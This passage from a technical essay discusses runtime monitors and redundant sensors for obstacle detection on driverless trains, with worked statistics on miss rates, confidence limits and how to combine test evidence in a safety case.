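They tested the monitor on 28,283 generated pictures containing 43,638 signs. The smallest of their three networks made 25,514 correct detections and 4,597 false ones. With the monitor, 21,714 correct detections and 2 false ones remained. The share of signs detected fell from 58 to 50 per cent because the monitor rejected 3,800 correct detections. The monitor could not recover the roughly 18,000 signs that the network missed, because it examines only the signs that the network reports.

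The reduction in false detections is impressive, but the researchers made the pictures by altering a small number of sign images and pasting them onto views from a train. A few thousand variations on the same clean sign provide little evidence about performance on bent or snow-covered signs.

An obstacle detector cannot simply copy this arrangement, because a monitor that checks only reported obstacles would remove false alarms but occasionally also the report of a real person. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) shows this problem in a small trial with 40 real intrusions. An infrared motion sensor detected all 40 but also produced 39 false triggers. Requiring an ultrasonic distance sensor to confirm each detection removed every false trigger but reduced the number of intrusions detected to 34. A less rigid rule that weighed the evidence from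 both sensors detected 38, also without a false trigger.

For the driverless train, the monitor should instead check the answer "clear". Designers could require the classifier to mark both rails up to the braking distance, and the monitor could check that the marks form two unbroken lines. If they did not, the train would slow down. A person lying between the rails might leave both lines visible, so this check would catch only some of the obstacles the classifier misses.

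#### Testing the monitor

A monitor's usefulness depends on how many of the classifier's misses it catches, but testers often instead measure how well it recognises unfamiliar images. A monitor may reject 95 per cent of pictures with heavy snow and still catch only half the misses, if the other half are people in ordinary-looking pictures.

A tester can run the classifier and the monitor together on the same random encounters. Suppose the classifier misses 80 of 2,000 obstacles, and the monitor catches 72 of these misses. The pair then misses 8 obstacles, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 0.7 per cent. The tester should choose the monitor's threshold beforehand on other images, and repeat the joint test whenever the supplier retrains the network.

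The same trial has to include long stretches of empty track. At 25 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of normal frames would do so 900 times per hour. If engineers then require several rejections in a row before the train brakes, they have changed the system and must measure its misses again.

### When confidence multiplies

The miss rate of any two safeguards can be written as a product:

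P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

This formula holds even if A's and B's misses are not independent, provided the tester measures the second factor on obstacles that A has missed, instead of assuming that B performs as well on them as on all obstacles. Redundant channels, extra sensors and monitors can each reduce the miss rate by such a factor.

Test results and prior evidence combine by multiplying odds. With a prior belief of 70 per cent, the odds in favour of the detector are 7 to 3. In the earlier example, 23,300 clean encounters multiply these odds by about eight, to 19 to 1. The assessor may multiply the odds again only for new evidence. If a supplier tests a detector with 100 dummies and an assessor repeats the test with the same dummies in the same places, the two tests are close to a single test. Likewise, an assessor who has used a robustness proof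 to set the prior cannot count it again when calculating the statistical limit.

Other findings support separate claims, and there is no agreed way to combine them numerically. An inspection may establish that the training data include people in snow, a heat map may show that the network responds to the person, and a proof may rule out certain attacks on particular images. A safety case needs such findings, but an assessor cannot use them to lower a measured miss rate from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The assessor could give them a numerical weight only if they had a track record like that of the 40 earlier detectors.

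For the six-channel train, the most valuable data would be the results of all six channels on the same encounters, together with the weather, light, location and type of obstacle. A fleet of 100 trains with two encounters each per day would need about 34 years to collect the 2.5 million encounters required for a direct test. Staged tests could reveal much sooner whether the channels tend to fail together. If all six channels missed the same 20 of 50 people in low sun, and low sun occurred in 1 encounter in 100, the calculated hazard rate would be too low by a factor of about a million.

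A favourable result would take more work. For a condition that occurs in 1 encounter in 10,000, about 250 independent staged encounters without a joint miss would give an upper limit of 1.2 per cent on the joint miss rate in that condition. The condition would then contribute at most 1.2 in a million to the overall joint miss rate, which is the train's entire allowance. If that allowance were split equally among ten such conditions, each would need about 2,500 encounters, and the railway would still have to show that it had not overlooked any other conditions.
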